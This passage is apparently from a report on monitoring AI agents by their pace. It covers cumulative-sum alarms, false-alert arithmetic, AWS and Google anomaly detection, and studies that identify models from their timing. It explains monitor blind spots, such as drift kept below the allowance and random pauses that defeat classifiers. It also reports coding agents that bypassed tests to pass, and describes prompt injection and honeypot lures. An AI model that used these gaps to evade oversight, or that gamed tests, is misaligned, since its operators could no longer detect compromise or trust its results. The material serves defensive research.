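The monitor keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero. Each hour it adds the number of calls in that hour, x_t, and subtracts an allowance, k. If the result is negative, it resets S to zero so that a long quiet period does not delay later alarms. It raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level, h.

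The allowance lies between the normal rate, λ0, and the higher rate that the operator wants to detect, λ1. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* gives the standard formula:

k = (λ1 − λ0) ÷ ln(λ1 ÷ λ0)

This choice makes S a running measure of how much better the counts fit the higher rate than the normal one. For a change from 20 to 30 calls an hour, the allowance k is 10 ÷ ln(1.5), or about 24.7 calls an hour. An agent at its normal pace averages 4.7 calls an hour less than the allowance, so S keeps returning to zero. At 30 calls an hour, S rises by 5.3 an hour on average and would reach an alarm level of 25 after about 4.7 hours. Since the monitor updates once an hour, the alarm usually comes at the fifth or sixth hour.

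The table shows five invented hours after such a change.

| Hour | Calls | Standard deviations above 20 (Poisson) | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 33 | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 1.6 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 31 | 2.5 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.7 | 27.5 |

No single hour passes three standard deviations, but the cumulative sum passes 25 in the fifth. A short burst has the opposite result. One hour with 35 calls triggers the single-window test at once but raises the cumulative sum only to 10.3, and about three normal hours bring it back to zero. (A big enough burst triggers both.)

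The single-window test would probably catch the lasting change eventually, because an agent averaging 30 calls an hour makes 34 or more in about one hour in four. But, still assuming Poisson counts, it gives a false alarm about once in 370 hours, whereas the cumulative sum gives at most one in about 25,000 hours, on average. Raising the single-window threshold to 41 calls would cut its false alarms to roughly one in 40,000 hours, but it would then take about 31 hours, on average, to detect the change.

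People usually choose h by deciding how often they can tolerate a false alarm. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* calls the expected number of readings between false alarms the average run length, and suggests 20 for a yellow alert, 50 for orange and 100 for red. With hourly readings, even the red alert would sound by mistake about every four days for each agent, so a company running hundreds of agents would need a much longer average run length. Watching several signals at once adds false alarms. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare compromises are.

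Dubey set the threshold more directly, by running the monitor on healthy sessions, recording each session's highest score, and choosing a value that only a set share of those scores exceeded. This works for any score and accounts for burstiness without a formula.

The cumulative sum is at least as vulnerable to overdispersion as the single-window test. If calls arrive in groups of four, the level of 25 produces a false alarm every few days instead of every few years. The cumulative sum is also sensitive to errors in the baseline. Suppose the true rate is 20, but a quiet sample gives an estimate of 18, and the operator again sets the allowance k to detect a 50% increase. Then k falls to 22.2, and the guaranteed average time between false alarms drops from about 25,000 hours to about 170. A baseline estimated from one day of bursty counts could easily be off by 2 calls, since its standard error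 is 1.8. Two weeks of counts would reduce the standard error to 0.5.

Changes smaller than the allowance do not build up. At an average of 24 calls an hour, the sum still tends to fall, so an agent could work 20% faster indefinitely without reliably triggering an alarm. The operator can lower k to catch this, but this requires a higher h and a longer wait. To catch slowdowns, a second sum adds k and subtracts the number of calls. For a fall from 20 to 10 calls an hour, its k is 14.4.

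The baseline must not include the change that the monitor is looking for. *FluBreaks*, a system for detecting flu outbreaks from Google search data, compares the current week with a seven-week baseline but leaves a one-week gap between them. The gap keeps the first days of an outbreak from counting as normal. An agent monitor could do the same, though a one-week gap would not keep a compromise that began a month ago out of the baseline.

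A monitor can update its score after every call, without waiting for the hour to end, by running a cumulative sum on the times between calls. *CUSUM Design for Detection of Event-rate Increases* (Bourke, 2021) provides tables for this method. The tables assume a Poisson process, so bursts would still need separate treatment.

Short sessions are a more basic obstacle. Dubey compared a monitor that accumulated evidence with a simpler one that did not, using 1,002 runs with a deliberately introduced failure. The accumulating monitor detected 9 percentage points more failures when the run had three steps or fewer left, and 40 points more when it had at least nine. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of other researchers' agent traces, 61% of failures ended within three steps of starting. The accumulating monitor caught only 4.8% of failures in that collection at a target false-positive rate of 5%, about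 the same as random flagging. These monitors also read the agents' text, so one limited to pacing would have even less information.

An operator can carry the sum from one session to the next, which suits lasting changes such as a new model or a persistent goal. But successive sessions are not independent, because one difficult project can keep an agent busy for days. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends change-point alarms of this kind for deployed language models and treats dependence between records as the normal case. Xie adds that a real change may also invalidate the old calibration, in which case the operator has to build a new baseline before relying on the alarms again.

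### What Amazon and Google measure

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* tells operators to keep a separate baseline for each agent, warning that one threshold for all agents will either miss problems or raise false alarms. It suggests measuring an agent's rate of API calls (requests to other software), how often it makes decisions, how much data it accesses, and its errors and resource use. For a coding agent, it suggests tracking the rate of code commits and the commands executed, and for a customer-support agent, the volume of outgoing email. Where several agents work together, AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* adds the rate of messages between them and the time they take to respond.

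AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* gives the most specific numbers. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data, then issuing a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. If an hourly measurement were normally distributed, it would stray more than two standard deviations from its mean about once a day. The same page suggests separate alarms when token use reaches five times the session average or tool calls reach three times their baseline rate. For the agent in the worked example, the tool-call alarm would go off at 60 calls an hour, so it would miss both the 35-call hour and the lasting rise to 30. This alarm suits its stated purpose of stopping runaway costs, because an agent stuck in a loop can easily triple its calls, but it can miss a hijacked agent, which doesn't need to make that many.

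CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, can fit the baseline automatically. It trains on up to two weeks of data, accounts for hourly, daily and weekly patterns, and lets the operator exclude unusual periods such as the release of a new version. It keeps retraining as the data changes. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends updating baselines weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually cause every day to be flagged as abnormal.

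These moving baselines can hide gradual drift, although AWS presents them as a way to catch it. If an agent's call rate rises by 5% a week and the monitor compares each week only with the one before, the rate can nearly double in 14 weeks without any week looking unusual. Keeping an old baseline for the same agent version alongside the moving one would expose the change.

These pages give engineering advice on what to measure and how to respond, including automatic suspension, but none of them reports how many compromised agents the alarms catch or how often the alarms are false. An operator who follows the advice would still have to find out how well it works.

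Google's Agent Anomaly Detection became available in private preview in September 2026 for agents on Google's platform. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, fast statistical and machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions from the logs. A second layer then evaluates those sessions and explains the results, and a third examines individual tool calls. The system looks for tool misuse, endless loops, excessive use of resources and agents that abandon their assigned role. It analyzes sessions in the background, so it does not slow the agents down.

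Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The agent produces no errors and may not break any explicit rule, but the repeated calls are unusual. They could be a routine export or the theft of a company's stock list, and a monitor can't tell which from the number of calls. Google therefore has a language model read the session, and requires customers to log prompts and responses. The complete system thus uses content, though its first layer may use some of the same signals as a detector that ignores content. Google Cloud does not specify which statistics that layer uses.

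The arrangement saves money because the expensive language model reads only a fraction of the sessions, but that model can't catch compromised sessions that the statistical models miss. If the statistical models flag 60% of compromised sessions and the language model correctly identifies 90% of those, the system catches 54%. An attack that leaves the statistics unchanged may never reach the language model, even if that model could have detected it.

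Google Cloud's overview gives no detection rates, but the company has published figures for one later addition, a detector for wasted tokens, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*. The detector looks for signs such as a sharp rise in token use from one reply to the next, then uses Google's Gemini model to assess whether the work is legitimate. In simulated reviews of legal documents, adding it raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions that Google caught from 29% to 76%, with no extra false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. The misuse in those sessions was the excessive token use itself, which is the easiest case for a monitor that counts tokens. The test did not involve hijacked or misaligned agents, and the figures do not separate the contribution of the token counts from that of Gemini's analysis of the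 conversation.

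## Why would most pacing alerts be false?

If compromised sessions are rare, most pacing alerts will probably come from normal sessions, because there are far more of them. Harmless changes in an agent's work add to the false alerts, because they can alter its pace as much as an attack would.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions in a week, of which 10 are compromised. A monitor with 80% recall flags 8 of the 10. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 normal sessions. The security team receives about 108 alerts, 8 of them real, so the precision is 7.4%. In general:

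precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are both compromised and flagged, and the denominator is the share that the monitor flags, compromised or not. In this example, the fraction is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.00999).

Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 10 compromised sessions would still have a precision of only 9.1%. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag no more than 8 normal sessions, a false-positive rate of about 0.08%.

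The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before any alert, the odds that a session is compromised are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies those odds by 80, the recall divided by the false-positive rate, which makes them 80 to 999, or about 1 to 12. The alert is strong evidence, but compromised sessions are so rare that most alerts are still false.

The table shows the precision of a monitor with 80% recall.

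| Compromised sessions | 5% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

For the same reason, the precision that researchers measure for trace detectors depends on how many compromised sessions they put in the test.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument well known in computer security. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The anomaly detectors Axelsson reviewed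 all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Axelsson also cited research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

Axelsson acknowledged that the example fits masqueraders less well, because they may leave traces in far more records. The same is true of some agent compromises. If someone connects a different model to an account, every later session on that account is compromised, so the monitor has many chances to detect the change. The original argument fits a hijack that lasts one session better.

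Nobody knows how common compromised sessions are, and the answer depends on what counts as one. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents 1,300 times on 20 long programming tasks and found that 13.8% of the runs included at least one attempt to cheat. GPT-5.5 submitted work that bypassed the tests in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. A monitor that detected such runs with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 97% for GPT-5.5 and 29% for Claude Opus 4.7. So the base rate may not be a problem for an operator looking for shortcuts by a model that often takes them, but hijacks are presumably much rarer in everyday use.

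### Several tests at once

A monitor that tests several signals has more chances to raise a false alert. If it tests all four components of pacing, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and the errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of normal sessions. That is about 394 false alerts in the example. Even if the extra signals let it catch all 10 compromised sessions, its precision would be about 2.5%.

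Testing every step has the same effect. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step, a monitor would flag about 9.5% of normal sessions that last 100 steps, again assuming independent errors. An operator comparing two products therefore needs to know whether each vendor's false-positive rate is per step or per session.

The operator can keep the total near 1% by setting each of the four signals to 0.25%, though this reduces recall somewhat. In practice the signals are correlated. An agent that reasons for longer also has a higher step latency and takes fewer actions per minute, so one cause can trigger three alarms. This correlation keeps the combined false-positive rate below 3.9%, but agreement among the signals therefore adds little confirmation.

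### Unusual does not mean malicious

An alert can correctly detect a change in an agent's pace even when the agent has not been compromised. This distinction is central to Sommer and Paxson's 2010 critique of anomaly detection in computer networks. They observed that machine learning works well when it has examples of everything it must recognize, as a spam filter does. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and flags whatever differs from them. That works only if the examples cover nearly all normal activity, and network traffic is too varied for that.

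They also described a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what a security team needs to know. The detector reports a deviation from the baseline, and an analyst must then find out what it means. Every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, whereas a poor product recommendation costs a shop almost nothing. The gap is especially wide for pacing, because an analyst can't tell what an agent was doing from an alert that its reasoning was a third of its usual length.

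Unusual activity by AI tools is often harmless. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes a review of about 73,000 security alerts about AI tools at many companies, though these alerts did not come from pacing monitors. The review classified 94.1% as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its permission safeguards turned off. Only 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts, were real attacks. Many of the alerts arose because coding agents routinely open command shells, read stored credentials and download software, which looks like the start of an intrusion.

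Sommer and Paxson suggested a response to their own criticism, which is to look for something more specific than a departure from normal. Oprea and colleagues built a malware detector that did this successfully by starting with rarely visited new websites. A pacing monitor could likewise look for a burst of tool calls just after an agent reads an outside web page. But it would miss attacks its designers had not thought of. Axelsson considered it an open question whether anyone could detect novel attacks or masqueraders without anomaly detection.

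Another reply is that an operator need not treat each alert as conclusive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* accepts that acting on every alert is expensive and that ignoring alerts makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting. Waiting could help because a second, independent alert about the same session would multiply the odds of compromise by 80 again, to 6,400 to 999, raising the probability from 7.4% to about 86%.

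Repeated alerts may not be independent. Waiting for a second alert works well when false alerts come from random noise, but an agent that is slow because its task is hard will still be slow an hour later. A second alert with the same harmless cause adds almost no evidence, and a short hijack may be over before the second alert arrives. How much an operator gains by waiting, or by adding other kinds of evidence, therefore depends on what caused the false alerts.

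### Harmless causes of a change in pace

A false-positive rate holds only while normal behaviour stays the same. Suppose a monitor's scores follow a normal distribution, and the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of normal sessions exceed it. If a software update then raises every score by one standard deviation, 9.2% of normal sessions will exceed the threshold. In the example of 10,000 sessions, false alerts would rise from 100 to about 920.

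Many ordinary changes, such as asking several questions at once, can alter an agent's pacing enough to trigger an alert. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, questions from 13 benchmarks, either singly or in groups of 5, 10 or 15. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,973 reasoning tokens per question when questions were asked singly, 1,261 in groups of five, and 689 in groups of 15. o1's average fell similarly, from 2,926 to 731. Average accuracy rose slightly for both models, so they were not neglecting the questions.

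Both models are now old, and a newer one might respond less strongly, but the experiment clearly shows deliberation falling 77% with no compromise. An operator watching for agents that cut corners would look for this kind of drop. Whether a monitor records a drop or a rise also depends on what it counts. Fifteen questions at 689 tokens each come to about 10,300 tokens, so reasoning per request rises to three and a half times its former level, while reasoning per question drops by three-quarters.

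Srivastava and colleagues also measured how reasoning length varies by task. With the same settings, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 1,080 reasoning tokens on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 9,767 on a set of mathematics problems. A user who switched from general-knowledge questions to mathematics would increase the agent's reasoning about ninefold.

Difficulty can also depend on how a particular attempt goes. In one task set by Desai and colleagues, moving a robotics program to a different software library, successful runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed runs a median of 9 million. On another task, the two medians were nearly equal. A struggling agent may therefore look much busier than a successful one, but operators cannot rely on that difference.

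Changing the model or the software around it can affect token use more than changing the task does. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run with Terminus 2, an open-source agent program, and 4.8 million with OpenAI's Codex. In Terminus 2, Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million, 11 times as many as GPT-5.5. Updating a model would normally change token use less than switching to another company's model. Some of the difference may not be harmless, because more than half of the failures that Desai and colleagues classified for GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 involved cheating, which may have shortened some runs.

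The experiment did not separate the effect of the tools from that of the prompts and other software. A new tool could plausibly raise or lower the count. If it does in one call what used to take five, the agent calls tools less often, but if the agent has to learn how to use it, the first few sessions may take longer.

Errors are also routine in agents' work. In the same experiment, 8% to 13% of tool calls failed, depending on the software. Agents rarely retried a failed call in exactly the same way, but they often repeated calls for no obvious reason. Repeats made up 32% of the calls in Terminus 2 and 4% in Claude Code, the program with the fewest. One run made 877 identical calls in a row. In three of the five main programs, success rates fell as the repeated stretches got longer, so repetition was a sign of trouble, but usually the agent was just stuck.

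Text generation slows in long sessions, as Zhu and colleagues measured, and the agent has more time to get stuck. Tests by Bian and colleagues suggest that provider load can affect recorded timing more than these effects do. Caching also affects timing. A provider can store its processed version of a prompt so that the model does not have to process the whole text again at the next step. If the stored copy expires while a session is idle, the next step takes longer even though the agent has done nothing different.

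The problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 combined several of these causes. Internal tests had found that medium reasoning effort was much faster and only slightly worse on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The later bug came from Anthropic's attempt to make sessions resume faster after more than an hour idle. The change was supposed to discard the model's earlier reasoning only once, but it kept doing so.

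### What an operator can explain from the logs

An operator can anticipate or explain some of these changes by recording more about each session. The table lists what to record and what would remain unclear.

| Cause | What to record | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or tool | The version of each, for every session | Changes that a vendor makes without notice |
| Reasoning effort | The setting in force for each request | Changes in how the model interprets the setting |
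| Provider load | Output tokens as well as seconds | Delays on steps with little output |
| Caching | Cached tokens and idle time | Bugs in the provider's cache |
| Longer context | Prompt length at each step | Whether the agent is stuck or has a new goal |
| Several questions in one prompt | The number of questions | How hard each question is |
| Harder task | The type of task requested | Differences in difficulty within a type |
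| Errors and retries | Error messages and repeated calls | Whether a failure was an accident or a probe |

The first five are mostly technical facts that software can record automatically. It would be risky to silence the monitor for a day after each update while a new baseline builds up, because an attacker may be active that day or may have tampered with the update.

Even these records depend on the vendor. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the three changes behind the complaints reached different groups of users on different schedules. Two teams in one company could therefore have seen different changes in pace, or only one team could have seen a change. A log of the company's own deployments would not have explained the difference. Recording the Claude Code version would have helped identify the last fix, which arrived in a numbered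 release on 20 April.

Task difficulty is harder to account for, because the findings of Bai and colleagues suggest that neither an expert's rating nor an earlier attempt at the same problem reliably predicts how many tokens an agent will use. Settings and deployment records don't predict it either. A monitor might be able to predict it by reading the request and the agent's work, but it would then no longer be content-blind.

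In the worked example, the operator would have to use the logs to rule out 92 of the 100 false alerts, without discarding any of the 8 real ones, before the remaining alerts were as likely to be real as false. Ruling out half of the false alerts would raise the precision only from 7.4% to about 14%.

Many security teams cannot yet make such corrections. In a November 2026 survey, 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents' activity (Geller, 2026, *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*). The survey came from Abnormal AI, which sells security software based on behavioural monitoring and so has an interest in the subject.

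*Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about two in five survey respondents rated their organizations very or extremely effective at maintaining baselines for agents. Roughly half of the organizations had such baselines, while 76.2% had them for users' sign-ins. Yet about 72% of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities, which include agents, than from people. These are self-assessments, and the survey did not test whether the baselines worked.

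A security chief in Pogorelec's article described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team that sees network traffic from such an agent might not be able to tell which agent produced it. The team then could not choose the right baseline, even if it had carefully recorded one for each version and task.

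## Can pace show that a different model or operator is acting?

Someone who steals an agent's credentials can act in its name, whether through another model, a script or by hand. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) documents five incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which agents' credentials were stolen or misused. It explains that agents often inherit the passwords and access tokens on a developer's computer, which work for anyone who copies them. The model can also change without a theft, if a provider quietly serves a cheaper one than the customer is paying for.

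A change of model or operator could alter the pace of activity on the account. Experiments show that timing can often identify which of several known agents is acting. It is harder to detect that an unfamiliar model or operator has replaced a known agent, and no published study appears to have tested whether pace alone can reveal this.

### Recognizing known agents

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website and recorded visits by six web agents: AutoGen, Browser Use, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern. They ran each agent 30 times with the same instructions to visit seven pages in order. Thirty people did the same task, and three traditional crawlers, which follow links without a language model, made 30 visits each. Using only nine timing measures, including the gaps between requests, the request rate and the time spent on each page, a classifier correctly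 identified which of the ten sources (counting the people as one) had made a visit 85.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

A source's F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most of that source's visits and seldom mistakes other visits for them. From timing alone, the classifier scored 0.98 to 1.00 for the crawlers, 0.95 for ChatGPT, 0.90 for Claude and Gemini, 0.79 for Skyvern, 0.75 for Browser Use, 0.72 for AutoGen and 0.54 for people. The crawlers made the task easier, and without them the average falls from 0.85 to 0.79. Adding mouse movements, typing and other browser behaviour raised accuracy to 100% for the agents and people, but some of those measures also involved timing.

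AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences in their timing came mostly from the software around it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) instead kept the software the same and changed the model. They had 14 models attempt 1,050 tasks, either answering questions from Wikipedia or shopping on Amazon, and recorded every click, scroll and keypress. The average F1 score for identifying the model was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.97.

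The most informative features in that experiment were mainly about timing, such as how much the gaps between actions varied and how long the model waited before its first action. But the classifier also used click positions, scrolling and page visits. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested timing by itself only in a smaller experiment with three models, each running on two different server programs. A classifier trained on timing from one server program scored 0.80 or 0.85 on the other, while one trained on everything except timing scored 0.70 to 0.73. With training data from both server programs, timing alone scored about 0.93. But three models are much easier to tell apart than 14, so these scores do not show how well timing alone would do in the main experiment.

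An observer can also recognize agents without access to the pages they visit. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, studied the encrypted traffic between users and 50 specialized agents, measuring the number of packets and the amount of data in each short interval. Image generation, for example, produced some text, then a wait, then a large burst of data. Their classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.87 and was 94.1% accurate at telling which of five activities was under way. The researchers wrote prompts to bring out each agent's special functions, which probably made the traffic more distinctive than in everyday use.

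| Study | What the classifier told apart | Result with all features | Result with timing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Six agents, people and three crawlers | 100% accuracy, without the crawlers | 85.7% accuracy |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models in the same software | F1 of 0.73 to 0.79 | F1 of 0.80 to 0.94, but for only three models |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 specialized agents | F1 of 0.87 | Timing combined with packet counts and sizes |

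These methods need many observations to work well. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, a classifier using timing alone scored only about 0.30 after the first few requests. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier, which used all their features, scored 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. An intruder who used a stolen credential for five calls could finish before a classifier had enough data.

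### Why a steady agent is easier to recognize than a fast one

How well an interval identifies an agent depends on how much it varies. The coefficient of variation measures this as a proportion of the average:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 19, 21, 20, 19 and 21 seconds between its actions. The mean is 20 seconds and the standard deviation is 1, so the coefficient of variation is 0.05. A faster agent leaves gaps of 3, 1, 11, 2 and 3 seconds. Its mean and standard deviation are both 4 seconds, so its coefficient is 1.

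Suppose a different model takes over each account and makes the average gap 25% longer. The slow, steady agent's typical gap becomes 25 seconds, five standard deviations above normal, so a monitor could notice the change after a single action. The fast, erratic agent's average gap rises to 5 seconds, only a quarter of a standard deviation above normal. If the gaps are independent, the monitor would have to average about 144 of them, or 12 minutes of activity, before the difference reached three standard errors.

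Kang and colleagues calculated the coefficient for each agent's request rate across its 30 runs. Claude was fast and Gemini was slow, but both were consistent, and the classifier identified them well from timing. AutoGen and Browser Use varied more from run to run and were harder to identify. The classifier's nine measures did not include the coefficient, because calculating it requires runs already known to come from the same agent, which an operator with a baseline has.

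ChatGPT is an exception to this pattern. The gaps between its requests varied more than any other agent's, because it sent requests in short bursts separated by long pauses, and seven of its 30 runs took around 700 seconds. Yet it had the highest timing score of the six agents. An erratic pace can be distinctive too, if no other agent is erratic in the same way. A monitor needs less data to notice a change in a steady pace, though an intruder who knew the interval could copy it with a timer.

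### Noticing that a familiar agent has changed

A classifier trained on ten known agents will assign every session to one of the ten, even when a different agent produced it. To detect an unknown agent, it also needs a way to tell when none of the ten fits. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving one model out of the training data at a time and measuring how well the classifier separated the omitted model's sessions from those of the other 13. The AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance, exceeded 0.60 for most models and reached 0.84 for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions.

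A classifier can easily identify a model it was trained on, yet fail to flag the same model as unknown when it is left out of training. Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to identify when it was included. When it was left out, the AUROC for detecting it as unknown was between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets of tasks. This is worse than chance, meaning the classifier tended to rate its sessions as more familiar than those of models it was trained on.

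An operator's problem is slightly different because only one agent should be using the account. The monitor only has to distinguish a substitute from that agent's baseline, not from 13 known models, which should make the task easier. But it has no examples of the substitute to train on, and it must not flag a change in the legitimate agent as a substitution.

Those harmless changes are a serious problem. Kang and colleagues warn that timing may drift with the task, the website, network conditions and the version of the agent, none of which their experiment varied systematically. Lugoloobi and colleagues did vary some of these conditions, using their full set of features:

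| What changed between training and testing | F1 score before | F1 score after |
|---|---|---|
| A different set of tasks on the same website | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| A different website | 0.71 to 0.81 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Different software around the model | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| A prompt that prescribed how to browse | 0.92 | 0.44 |

The classifier could no longer recognize the models reliably after each change, even though the models themselves were the same. When the software was different, the classifier did about as well as guessing. This could partly help in detecting stolen credentials, since a thief is likely to use them with different software. But an update to the operator's own software could look just as unfamiliar. Training the classifier on data from both kinds of software helped considerably, and it then scored 0.74 to 0.81 on either one.

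Differences in pace can also come from the server. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that models answering the same prompt differ in packet rate and response time, but notes that its traffic plots cannot separate the time a model takes to generate text from the effects of the system serving it.

Researchers trying to detect substituted models have mostly examined the text of the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could evade an audit by recognizing test questions or by mixing answers from the real model with those from a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for individual answers that the advertised model was unlikely to write, after allowing for differences in the provider's settings. It can detect a provider that substitutes only a small share of answers. A monitor of average pace would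 have difficulty detecting such a mixture, because most of the timing would still come from the real model.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes using latency as part of an agent's identity. In its example, an agent is documented as responding in under 200 milliseconds but is measured at 220, and the mismatch is flagged. The paper lists model drift, competition for computing resources and malicious modification as possible explanations. Bian and colleagues measured such large swings in provider speed that a 10% difference would usually be weak evidence of anything malicious.

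*Agent Authenticator* proposes tying each credential to a piece of hardware, so that a stolen copy would be useless on another machine. An operator could also compare the calls arriving at a tool with the agent's log. If a thief is working from somewhere else, their calls will have no matching steps in the log, however well they imitate the agent's pace.

An intruder could hide which model it was using by adding random pauses between actions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added such delays, their classifier's scores fell sharply. The scores largely recovered after the researchers retrained it on sessions with delays, but an operator could not retrain a classifier this way for an intruder nobody had identified. However, random pauses would not reproduce the rhythm of the agent the intruder had replaced, so they might themselves set off an alarm.

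### Telling an AI from a person

A change in speed might show that a person has taken over an agent's account, or that an agent has taken over a person's. Researchers have used speed to tell people and agents apart in honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) hid instructions in a decoy server's login message, files and command results, asking the visitor to run a particular command. An ordinary attack script would ignore the request, but an AI agent or a person might obey it, so they used response time to distinguish agents from people. Their own test agents, which ran GPT-4o, typically responded within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the instructions and type a reply.

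Speed alone would not have distinguished AI agents from ordinary scripts, because most of the scripts also responded in under 1.7 seconds. In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8.1 million attempts and eight possible AI agents. By December 2025, according to Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the totals had risen to 16.6 million attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which had also passed the timing test.

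The threshold of 1.7 seconds now looks too low. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median step included 4.9 seconds of model generation, so the test would class many agents as possible humans. Reworr and Volkov describe one visitor who followed the hidden instructions but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and they judged that this was probably a person. But a model generating 80 tokens per second could write 800 tokens of reasoning in 10 seconds.

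The experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests the same difficulty. People were the hardest of the ten groups to identify from request timing, perhaps because a person reading a page and a model choosing its next action can both take several seconds.

Much finer timing, such as the gap between keystrokes, easily separates browsing agents and people. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents, each run for 1,000 sessions, with 56 students. The average gap between keystrokes was 1.4 milliseconds for Manus, 5.3 for Browser Use and 9.5 for Skyvern, while people were far slower and more variable. Some agents pasted whole passages instead of typing. A classifier using typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour told the agents and people apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999.

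Such quick typing comes from the software, not the model. Skyvern's code specifies a gap of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, which a developer could easily change. Measuring these gaps also requires a web page that records each keystroke. A company that logs only completed tool calls would not have this data, and a person using a stolen credential through a script would leave no keystrokes to measure.

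Few honeypots have caught AI agents in the wild, and Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) conclude that almost nothing is known about how attacking agents behave. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tested a newer honeypot design against agents they ran themselves. It identified the attacking model, out of 15, with about 90% accuracy, mainly by getting the agent to state its model's name or write some text. To identify the software around the model, the honeypot sometimes left a request unanswered and measured how long the software waited before giving up. This wait and other clues, such as how the software hid passwords from the model, identified the correct program out of four in 92% of runs. A default time limit is a useful clue because it is a fixed setting, unaffected by how much the model has to think about or how busy the provider's servers are.

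## Do hijacked agents use their tools at a different rate?

Planted text can take over an agent without changing the model, the software or the account, so any change in pacing must come from the agent's work. In recorded tests, hijacked agents tended to make more tool calls than agents doing only their assigned tasks, but the difference was too small for a monitor to identify them reliably. Researchers have mostly counted the calls without timing them, so there is almost no evidence on whether hijacked agents act faster or slower.

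### How planted text changes an agent's tool calls

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a database record. The attacker needs no access to the agent or its user. The attack can work because a language model does not reliably distinguish instructions from information. Many injections only partly succeed. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a test in which simple injections diverted web agents from the user's task in up to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%.

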